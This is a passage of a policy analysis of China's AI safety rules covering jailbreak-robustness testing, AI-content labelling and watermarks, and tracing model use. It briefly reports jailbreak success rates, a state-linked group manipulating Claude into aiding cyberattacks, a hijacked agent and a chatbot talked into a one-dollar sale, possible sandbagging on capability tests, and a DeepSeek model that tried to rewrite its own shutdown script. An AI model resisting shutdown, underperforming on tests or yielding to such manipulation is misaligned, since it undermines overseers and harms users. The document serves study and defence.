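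The platform's report on the first quarter of 2026, announced in May in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is probably because companies know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests and have commercial and legal reasons to do so. More refusal training does little about loss of control, which concerns what a model does without being asked, such as deceiving its testers. The Chinese output tests do little about it either, because they assess one answer at a time and have no category for a model that misrepresents its own behaviour.

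In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may reflect new tests or a new scale.

A model's score on Concordia AI's index can rise because the model got better at biology, even if its safeguards stayed the same, so a rising score doesn't show that safeguards are getting worse. The risk does rise in that case, but a reader who wants to know about robustness needs separate scores for capabilities and safeguards. The index doesn't seem to favour Chinese companies, since it rated two American model families as the most consistently low-risk.

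Chinese state bodies have begun testing in the same area. *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In February 2026 CAICT, a state institute, released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. A later issue of *AI Safety in China* explained that the earlier version tested content, resistance to attack and safety in applications, and that the new one adds deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The benchmark covers much of what GB/T 45654 leaves out, and the standard could refer to its tests.

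### How the best defences compare

American developers' strongest systems are considerably harder to break, although none is unbreakable. In January 2026 Anthropic described a version of its classifiers that needed less computation than before, adding roughly 1%, and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute saw a similar trend in 2025. They took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

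The US security company Gray Swan publishes third-party test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

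A small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance each time would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success, and 100 tries would succeed about 76% of the time. At 5.7%, 12 tries would give an even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and most people keep failing in the same way. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and only 1,179 people broke a model. Across all models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest.

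A low success rate per attempt protects a model better when the company notices repeated attempts and suspends the account. Under TC260-003, providers should act against a user who enters illegal requests three times in a row or five times in a day. Five attempts with a 1.4% success rate give an attacker about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once.

The results so far are easy to misread side by side:

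| Evaluator | Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% |
| *Security Stress Test*, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Successful attacks, by domain | 98% to 100% |
| Struppek and colleagues, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Harmful requests answered under attack | Up to 99.4% |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1.4% (chemical), 2.9% (biological) |

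CAISI and FAR.AI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro measure how much a model gives away once someone has a working attack. Gray Swan's figure also reflects how hard it is to find one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost certainly much easier to break than GPT-6.2 Astra, but the ratio of 99.4 to 1.4 does not measure how much easier.

FAR.AI avoids this problem by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Both of the weak models are American, so a developer's investment in safeguards explains robustness better than its country of origin does. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already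 use in their products, so it is hard for other developers to call the standard unrealistic.

Publishing model weights often limits how well Chinese developers can safeguard their models. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts current safeguards into five kinds: filtering training data, post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Only data filtering still offers much protection once people can download a model and run it without classifiers.

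### What a guardrail test would need

The routine guardrail test that Wang, the CAC official, called for could supplement the question bank. An outside team would have a fixed amount of expert time, perhaps 200 hours, to try to get answers that both sides agree a model must never give. It would report how long the first success took and whether the same approach worked on other requests. TC260 could then set a minimum number of hours and raise it as defences improve. For an open-weight model, the team should test the downloaded weights rather than the developer's app.

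The figure would depend on the team's skill, and a weak team would make every model look strong. One check is to give each team an older model with known weaknesses and see how quickly the team finds them. The results should also stay partly secret, at least until the developer has fixed the weaknesses the team found.

Testers would have to repeat the work after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts that, like the Chinese tests, measures how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation, found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. It tracked models from ten developers from 6 October to 5 November 2026. Most models' results changed little, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of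 the harmless prompts to about 57%. That is well short of the 95% that TC260-003 expects, though SecureBio deliberately chose harmless prompts that are close to hazardous ones, and the Chinese prompts mostly aren't. If a provider's model changed that much in a month, its earlier test result would no longer describe how the model behaves.

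## Labelling AI-generated content

Output tests stop when a chatbot gives its answer, but labels matter afterwards, when people copy the answer, post a picture or forward a video to someone who never saw where it came from. In version 1.0, TC260 covered labelling in two short clauses, 4.1.3(a) on labelling outputs clearly and 5.2 on explicit labels for people and implicit ones for machines. Within a year, China had binding rules that even set the height of the lettering. The rules work fairly well on content that passes through law-abiding companies, but poorly on content from anyone determined to deceive.

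### How the clause became binding

The detailed labelling rules are in two documents that took effect on 1 September 2025. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) set out who must label what. The standard GB 45438-2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets out how. As a GB standard, GB 45438-2025 is mandatory, unlike the standards on training data and outputs.

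The framework was only partly responsible for the labelling rules. In a February 2026 article, Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, traces the duty to label to rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023 (Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The CAC released its draft of the Measures in September 2024, the same month as version 1.0 of the framework. TC260 was recommending something the regulator was already doing, which probably explains why this clause became law so much faster than the others.

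### What people should see or hear

AI content that might confuse the public must carry a visible or audible label. The standard lists chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps, and generators of images, music and video as typical cases, so the requirement covers nearly every consumer AI product.

| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a superscript "AI" | Start, end or middle | Clear font and colour |
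| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a short-long-short-short rhythm | Start, end or middle | Normal speaking speed for words |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner, from the opening frame | 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |
| Chat window | Words | Beside the content, or always on screen | Clear font and colour |

A text label must mention both AI and "generated" or "synthesised". The lettering must be about 51 pixels high on a 1,024-pixel square image and 54 pixels high on a high-definition video. The video label may disappear after two seconds, and labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so someone who receives a clip taken from the middle may see no label.

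Yu explains that the drafters wanted to avoid interrupting readers and listeners. They modelled the superscript on the "TM" mark. The audio rhythm is Morse code for the letters A and I, though listeners who don't know the code will hear only four beeps. It is shorter than a spoken label, which matters because a voice assistant has to repeat its label in every round of conversation. The six Chinese characters for "generated by artificial intelligence" take two to three seconds to say at the standard's speaking speed.

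An inspector can measure the size of the lettering and how long the video label is shown, but has to judge legibility because the standard requires a clear font without setting a minimum contrast. White lettering on a white background would meet the size rule but be unreadable.

The Chinese central government also allows an exception when a user asks for a copy without the visible label. The provider may supply it after making the user's own labelling duties clear in the service agreement, and must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Advertisers and film-makers have good reasons to want such copies, but people planning a hoax want them too. If a hoax surfaces after six months, the provider may have already deleted the logs.

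### What the file must carry

Implicit labels go into the file's metadata, the descriptive information that a program stores alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. Every generated file must have a field called "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, with these entries:

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects it is |
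| ContentProducer, ProduceID | The company that generated it, and that company's unique number for it |
| ContentPropagator, PropagateID | The platform that spread it, and that platform's unique number for it |
| ReservedCode1, ReservedCode2 | Optional space for security data from the producer and the platform |

The Measures only encourage digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself, and the standard makes them optional. Yu acknowledges that the industry regards watermarks as more robust. The regulators chose metadata because many small and medium-sized websites couldn't have handled watermarks.

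In clause 5.2, TC260 wanted labels to cover "creation sources, transmission paths, and distribution channels". Under the standard, a file keeps only the names of its generator and the latest platform, because a full history would have cost platforms more to store and transmit. If a rumour has moved between platforms, the file won't show who posted it first, which is usually what someone investigating it wants to know.

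The optional security space matters because anyone can write text into a metadata field. Someone could mark a genuine photograph of a factory accident as AI-generated to discredit it. The Measures forbid malicious forgery of labels, but an unprotected label offers no way to detect it. In the standard's example, a company signs the metadata and stores the result in the security space. The example value is only 160 bits long, the length of a plain hash and much shorter than most digital signatures. If it is a plain hash, computed without a secret key, a forger could compute a matching one. The value also covers only the metadata, so a label could probably still pass the check after someone moved it to a different picture.

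### One image, three possible notices

If a shop owner asks a Chinese image generator for a picture of a flooded street, the generator prints a notice in the lower right corner and adds an AIGC field to the file's metadata, with Label set to 1, the company's name and a number for the picture. The field's platform entries initially repeat the generator's. When the owner posts the downloaded file on a social media platform, the platform must check the metadata.

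If the metadata is intact, the platform puts a conspicuous notice around the picture stating that it is AI-generated. It then enters its own name and number in the metadata as the latest platform.

The metadata could also have been lost on the way, perhaps because a messaging app saved the picture again as a new file. If the owner declares that the picture came from AI, the platform has only that declaration to rely on, so it notifies viewers that the picture may be AI-generated, and Label becomes 2. If the owner declares nothing but the platform detects the lettering in the corner or other traces of AI, it notifies viewers that the picture is suspected of being AI-generated, and Label becomes 3. In either case, the platform may not know which company's generator made the picture.

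If the platform finds no sign of AI generation and the owner does not declare it, the image of the flooded street appears without a notice. The owner has broken the law, because Article 10 of the Measures requires users to declare AI content when they publish it, but viewers cannot tell from the post.

The wording of the notice therefore depends on what happened to the file, not on how much of the picture is AI-generated. A file with intact metadata gets the definite notice even if its owner forgets to declare it as AI-generated, while a file that has lost its metadata gets the vaguer "may be" if its owner declares it. This is reasonable for the platform, which can't verify a declaration, but few viewers are likely to know the difference between "may be" and "suspected".

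### What survives editing

The three techniques fail under different kinds of handling. The table shows what usually happens to each mark after ordinary edits that are not meant to remove it.

| Edit | Visible mark | Metadata | Statistical watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Lost if the crop cuts off the corner | Depends on the software | Usually survives |
| Re-encoding, as when an app compresses a file | Survives | Often lost | Usually survives |
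| Screenshot | Survives if in the frame | Lost | Usually survives |
| Paraphrase of a text | Lost | Pasted text has none | Weakens, and may vanish |

Metadata is the most fragile kind of implicit label, and the only kind that China requires. When OpenAI began adding metadata to DALL-E 3 images in 2024, it warned that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploads and that screenshots lose it too. The Chinese rules partly solve the first problem, because platforms in China now have to read and write the metadata, but they don't solve the problem of screenshots.

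OpenAI used the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A C2PA record lists how someone made and edited a file and includes a hash of the content. The company that made the tool signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If somebody changes the content or moves the record to another file, the hash no longer matches. C2PA therefore requires a protection that the Chinese standard leaves optional. Camera makers can also use C2PA, so a news agency can show that a photograph came from a particular camera, which isn't possible with the AIGC field.

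A professor named Hong told China Daily that China was matching international best practice in content labelling. That is fair of the general approach, but the formats differ. A Chinese platform that checks only for the AIGC field would miss the label in a picture from an American generator that uses C2PA. Yu lists mutual recognition of implicit labels across platforms as one of the remaining tasks.

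Watermarks survive more editing because they are part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a way that a second program can recognise. By October 2025 Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) reports that a similar method still identified more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content, with fewer than one false alarm per million images.

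Text offers less room to hide a signal, so the method is statistical. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at every step, and nudged the model towards the green ones. (Strictly, the program sorts tokens, not words.) A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words and calculate

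z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The result z measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 green words. A count of 140 gives a z of 5.7, and chance would produce such a count less than once in 100 million texts. If somebody rewords the text so that the pattern survives in only half of it, the count falls to about 120 and z to 2.8, which chance would produce about once in 400 texts. At that threshold, a school checking thousands of essays would accuse innocent pupils. A longer text makes up for the loss, since z would return to 5.7 for a reworded text of 800 words. The same team got a similar result in a later study, where it needed about 800 words on average to detect watermarked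 text that people had thoroughly paraphrased, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Google uses a related technique in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) compared watermarked and ordinary answers in about 20 million live responses and found that users rated them equally well. The watermark is weak in short factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and translation can erase it.

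People who try to remove any of these marks can often succeed. In a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the invisible watermarks from a set of images with almost no loss of quality. Developers add text watermarks while the model is generating, so a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip that step. A compulsory watermark would therefore have bound the companies that already label their output but done little about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's downloadable models. It would still have kept a label on the many files that lose their metadata by accident, and regulators could have required it only of large companies, which could have managed it.

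### Detecting content without a label

When metadata is missing and the user doesn't declare that content is AI-generated, labelling depends on whether the platform can detect it. Yu states that the rules don't oblige platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the ability. In clause 4.2.3(c) of version 1.0, TC260 treated detection as needing more research, and CCTV News reports that version 3.0 still calls for building the capacity to identify such content.

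People generally find AI content hard to recognise, according to *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025). In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 pictures and were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Detection programs work much better on content similar to what they were developed on. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its image detector caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of non-AI images, but flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other companies' generators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) reports the same weakness in open-source detectors tested on fakes that had circulated on social media. Their AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on older test sets.

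Detection of AI-generated text has improved a great deal. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. Its tests used English, so the results may not carry over to Chinese.

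Even a low false alarm rate produces many wrong flags on a large platform. If users uploaded 100 million items a day, 10% of them AI-generated, a detector that performed as well as OpenAI's did on OpenAI's own images would correctly flag 9.8 million items and wrongly flag 450,000. If only 1% of the uploads were AI-generated, about a third of the flags would be wrong. With the 10% share, a watermark detector with one false alarm per million would wrongly flag about 90 items a day, which is a good argument for watermarks even though people can remove them.

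A photographer in China whose picture is wrongly flagged gets a notice that it is "suspected" of being AI-generated, and the Measures contain no procedure for contesting the notice. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced stricter penalties on 2 December 2026. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, the company will limit the reach of realistic AI content without a label and stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. However, creators who think Meta has made a mistake can ask for a review.

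### Compliance since September 2025

Large Chinese companies moved early. Linklaters' *China*, a note from the law firm, names Tencent, Douyin, RedNote, Weibo and DeepSeek as already acting when the rules took effect. Yu's article gives the regulator's preliminary figures for the first four months:

- Producers such as Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen and Wenxin labelled more than 150 billion items.
- They supplied users with more than one billion files containing labels.
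- Douyin, Bilibili, Xiaohongshu (RedNote) and Weibo, among others, put notices on more than 220 million items.

The first figure is the least informative. It works out at more than a billion labels a day, but only about one item in 150 became a labelled file. Most of the rest were presumably answers shown inside a chatbot, where a label adds little to what users already know. The 220 million notices on social media matter much more, because they reached people who could have mistaken the content for real. But an inspector would need to know how much AI content was posted without a notice, and the total doesn't show that.

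Yu also cites a survey of internet users that TC260's secretariat ran one month after the rules took effect. In it, 76.4% said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels worked as a warning and helped them recognise AI content. These are decent results for such a new system, but the secretariat also helps write the labelling guidelines, and asking people whether labels help them is a weaker test than counting their mistakes when they judge labelled and unlabelled posts.

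There is less evidence on penalties. The Measures set no fines and refer regulators to existing laws. In February Yu promised regular inspections and strict treatment of platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems, but gave no count of cases. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC has since sanctioned apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for breaking the labelling rules. Both belong to ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies and the owner of Douyin and Doubao.

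An outside audit would be more conclusive than the regulator's totals. Indicator, a publication Mantzarlis co-founded, ran one on Western platforms in 2025. Its staff published 516 posts containing AI content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only 30%. That October, The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial.

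The same method would work in China. An auditor could generate 500 pictures with the leading Chinese tools and post them as downloaded, then post a second set with the metadata removed. With 500 posts, the measured rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The auditor should also post genuine photographs to count false alarms, and would need far more than 500. If the platform flagged none of 500, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 600,000 false alarms a day on a platform with 100 million genuine uploads a day.

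### Honest users and everyone else

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI video of a new Maybach, a luxury car. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that many people congratulated him and "old friends" called to ask for loans. Wang actually owned a van worth less than a tenth as much. Labels suit this case well because Wang meant no great harm and a line of text in the corner would have prevented the misunderstanding.

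Cloned voices of Lei Jun, the head of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, are a harder case. Fake clips of Lei complaining about traffic jams and holiday schedules and swearing at people drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. Some of their makers would probably have left an automatic label in place, since a joke still works with a label, but others wanted listeners to believe the voice was real.

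The objection that people who use AI to deceive won't label their work is an old one. In 2024 the Mozilla Foundation rated visible labels and audible warnings a poor fit for the problem, partly because bad actors can easily get around them. The Chinese rules partly address this by putting the first duty to label on the company that makes the tool. The tool adds the label by default, and a user who wants to deceive has to break the law to remove it. The Measures also ban tools and services that help others remove labels maliciously. Yu mentions customers who abuse refund systems in online shops, presumably with AI pictures of damaged goods. A shop's software can check every such picture for the AIGC field at almost no cost, and it will catch customers who didn't think to remove the metadata.

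Labelling will not catch professional fraudsters. Version 1.0 of the framework lists synthetic faces and voices that defeat identity checks under the same risk as missing labels, but a fraudster attacking a bank's face recognition system is unlikely to submit a file marked as AI-generated. The bank needs better identity checks to stop such attacks.

Labels on some fakes can also make the others more convincing. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues (2020) measured this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings from fact-checkers on news headlines. When no headline had a warning, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false ones. When some did, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without. On these figures, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32% of them, since

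(36.2 − 29.8) ÷ (36.2 − 16.1) = 0.32

That is uncomfortably close to the 30% that Western platforms managed in Indicator's audit. The comparison is rough, because a warning that a story is false is stronger than a notice that AI made it, and the effect on unmarked posts probably changes with coverage. As labels become more common, people may rely on them more and trust an unmarked fake even more. Telling users that a missing label means nothing would help, but it is hard to teach people both to look for labels and to ignore their absence.

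AI labels can also make people doubt accurate content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some labelled as AI-generated. People believed the labelled headlines less, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The label indicates only origin, but many readers take it as a judgment of accuracy. China's rules make this mistake more likely than Meta's do, because they cover AI content whether or not anyone could take it for real. Meta exempts obvious fantasy and pictures with minor edits.

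The European Union faces the same choice. Its AI Act requires providers to mark AI output so that machines can detect it, but does not specify the technique. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a review for the EU's AI Office, examines how labels can be meaningful to the public without overwhelming people. China has so far chosen to label nearly all AI-generated content. This is easier to enforce because officials don't have to decide what looks realistic, but people who see the same label on a recipe, a song and a forged speech may stop noticing it.

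Accurate labels can also help developers keep synthetic data, one of the data risks in version 3.0, out of training sets. A developer's web crawler can read the AIGC field in a file's metadata and skip files with Label set to 1. This should work for images, audio and video from compliant tools, but it will miss most of the machine-written text on the web, because text pasted into a web page loses that metadata.

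## Limiting and tracing how models are used

In clause 4.2.2(a) of version 1.0, TC260 asked providers to fit a service to its users' actual situation, cut features that people might abuse, and offer nothing beyond the "preset scope". In clause 4.2.2(b), it asked for a better ability to trace the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. Both measures require someone to control access to the model. A company that runs its own chatbot has that control, but once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without going through any provider. Most of China's leading developers publish weights.

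### Keeping a service within its scope

A bank that wants its customer-service chatbot to discuss only banking can give the model a standing instruction to refuse other requests and add a classifier that blocks them. It can also limit the chatbot's connections to other systems, so that it can look up a balance but can't move money or run code. This is the strongest of these options because the model can't use a tool it doesn't have, even if it disregards its instructions. In December 2023, visitors to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to write computer code and agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, but no sale went through because the chatbot had no power to sell anything.

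An inspector can read the full list of connections but has to check for off-topic answers by sampling. Sending 300 requests would easily distinguish a chatbot that goes off topic 10% of the time from one that does so 1% of the time.

The clause restricts a general assistant much less, because its preset scope covers nearly anything a person might ask. TC260 didn't specify who sets the scope, so a company could satisfy the clause by defining the scope very broadly.

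### What end-use tracing has to trace

The term "end use" comes from export control. Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, an exporter of controlled goods submits documents on the buyer and the purpose, and the buyer promises not to change the purpose without permission. This works tolerably for a centrifuge because officials can visit the site where it is kept, but the use of a model leaves only records of conversations, and only if someone keeps them.

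Three other clauses of version 1.0 support the idea. In clause 5.1, TC260 calls for registering AI systems that exceed a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or are used in certain industries. Clause 5.2 calls for digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public. Under clause 6.2(e), service providers should review developers' responsibility statements so that the chain of responsibility can be traced back to every model they reuse.

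| Object of tracing | Question | Methods | Existing Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Which company runs this chatbot? | Registration, certificates | Providers that can shape public opinion must file with the CAC |
| User | Who asked for this, and why? | Identity checks, logs, monitoring | Real-name checks; network logs for at least six months |
| Model | Whose model is inside this product? | Declarations, fingerprints | Apps must display the name and filing number of the registered model they use |

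### Registration and certificates

Registration is the most developed of these methods in China. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider must pass a security assessment and file with the CAC if it offers the public a service that can influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, providers had filed 346 services. But the requirement depends on a service's influence on the public, not on the model's capability, so a company could train a very dangerous model for internal use without filing.

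A capability threshold is harder to set than clause 5.1 makes it sound. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

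which is about a third of the European threshold. A Chinese register with the same cut-off would have missed the model that made DeepSeek famous. TC260 also mentioned reasoning capacity, so it could set a threshold on test results instead, though a company could then hold back its model's performance on the tests.

A certificate can confirm which company runs an AI service. A trusted authority checks the company's identity and signs a small file linking its name to a cryptographic key, as already happens for bank websites. This would help users avoid impostors. The Chinese security company QAX had counted 2,650 imitation DeepSeek web addresses by early February 2025. But the certificate doesn't identify the model behind the service, so the company could replace the model without affecting the certificate.

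### Identity checks, logs and monitoring

Chinese providers can trace a chatbot account to a person through the phone number used to sign up, because telephone companies must check a customer's identity before issuing a number. The rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' identities by phone number or a similar method. The rules on generative AI require a provider that finds a user breaking the law to warn, restrict or suspend that user, keep records and report to the authorities.

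American companies mostly ask users for less identification. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government identity document from organisations that wanted API access to certain models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic identified the accounts from usage patterns, which it could do only because it kept records.

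Knowing users' identities also makes monitoring far more accurate. Suppose ten million people each have ten conversations a day with a chatbot, and a classifier for weapons-related requests wrongly flags one conversation in a thousand. That produces 700,000 false alarms a week, far too many to read. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a week, and false alarms fall at random, they will review only about 500 innocent accounts. Someone who makes five dangerous requests that week, each with a 90% chance of detection, will still reach three flags 99% of the time.

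In practice, some users trigger false alarms more often than others. A virologist will set off the classifier every week, so the provider needs a list of vetted professionals. An attacker can also borrow or buy other people's accounts.

People also lie about their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking steps and posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets.

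The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with how long weapons work can take. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began its sarin programme in 1993 and attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, by which time a provider keeping only the minimum would have deleted most of the evidence. A longer period would mean storing more of what hundreds of millions of people ask in private. Monitoring for weapons work also conflicts with clause 4.2.3(b) of version 1.0, in which TC260 wanted strict measures against systems that connect and analyse users' queries to profile them, because the monitoring has to connect and analyse queries too. TC260 didn't set a boundary between monitoring and profiling. That omission matters particularly in China, where political content has driven most binding AI rules and the same logs can identify someone who asks about a banned subject.

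### Finding the model inside a product

A company can rent or download a model, adapt it and sell the result under its own name. To follow clause 6.2(e), it would list the base model, the version, a hash of the weights and any later training. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document behind GB/T 45654, also tells providers who build on someone else's model to use one registered with the authorities. Both provisions rely on companies honestly declaring which model they used.

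In March 2026 a user of Cursor, an American coding tool, noticed a model name containing "kimi" in the data the product exchanged with its server. The company then confirmed that it had built its new Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University traced a Stanford student team's model to their own by showing that it could read characters on ancient bamboo slips, a skill their model had gained from unpublished data. The two models also made similar mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

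A developer can deliberately fingerprint a model before release by training it to give particular answers to secret questions, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor. An inspector who suspects that a product uses the model can then test the product with those questions. If an unrelated model would match a planted answer one time in a hundred, three or more matches in ten questions would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 tries, so the method can still work if later training has removed most of the fingerprints. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 fingerprints in a model with eight billion parameters without making it noticeably worse. Having many fingerprints is useful because the seller can block a question once it becomes public.

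Inspectors can also compare a product with the original weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. Ordinary compression can cause these differences, so they show that something has changed but not why. Comparisons of the parameters themselves can be just as hard to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group pointed to statistical similarities between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Huawei denied having built its model on Qwen.

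Fingerprints are more useful in disputes over licences and registration than in weapons control. An inspector has to be able to query the product, which isn't possible if someone runs the model privately. Everyone who downloads a public model also gets the same fingerprint, so it identifies the developer, not the user.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Agents complicate tracing because a website may receive a request from a program without being able to see the person the program is acting for. In version 3.0, TC260 lists stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive permissions among the risks of agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues describe how to build such identifiers on the login protocols that websites already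 use.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a train ticket for up to 800 yuan. The agent presents a signed token that identifies both itself and the customer and limits it to buying train tickets within that budget. The railway's site checks the signature, accepts the booking and logs it. If a malicious web page hijacks the agent and sends it to buy gift cards, the seller can refuse because the token doesn't cover them. The token puts the preset scope of clause 4.2.2(a) in a form that software can enforce.

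An agent can also leave out the token and operate a browser or phone as a person would. In December 2025, ByteDance launched a phone assistant that tapped through other companies' apps. Users reported that WeChat logged them out, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's access to WeChat. Identifiers would have let WeChat recognise the agent, though WeChat might have blocked it anyway for commercial reasons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists infrastructure for agents as a research priority.

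### One model, two deployments

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service and also releases the weights for download, mostly under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on use. The controls on a model therefore differ greatly depending on how people access it.

| Measure | DeepSeek's own service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preset scope | DeepSeek chooses the tools and filters | The user chooses them |
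| Identity check | At sign-up | None |
| Logs | DeepSeek keeps them | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | DeepSeek can suspend an account | Nobody has to monitor |
| Fixing a flaw | One update reaches everyone | Each user must install it |

The difference also affects how the model behaves. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

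Someone who asks DeepSeek's chatbot for help with a nerve agent leaves an account, a phone number and a log. If the same person downloads the model's weights, removes its refusals and runs it on a private server, DeepSeek has no record of the request, and the police would have to rely on other evidence, such as purchases of chemicals. Clause 4.2.2(b) is ineffective in this case, and filtering the training data is one of the few measures that still works.

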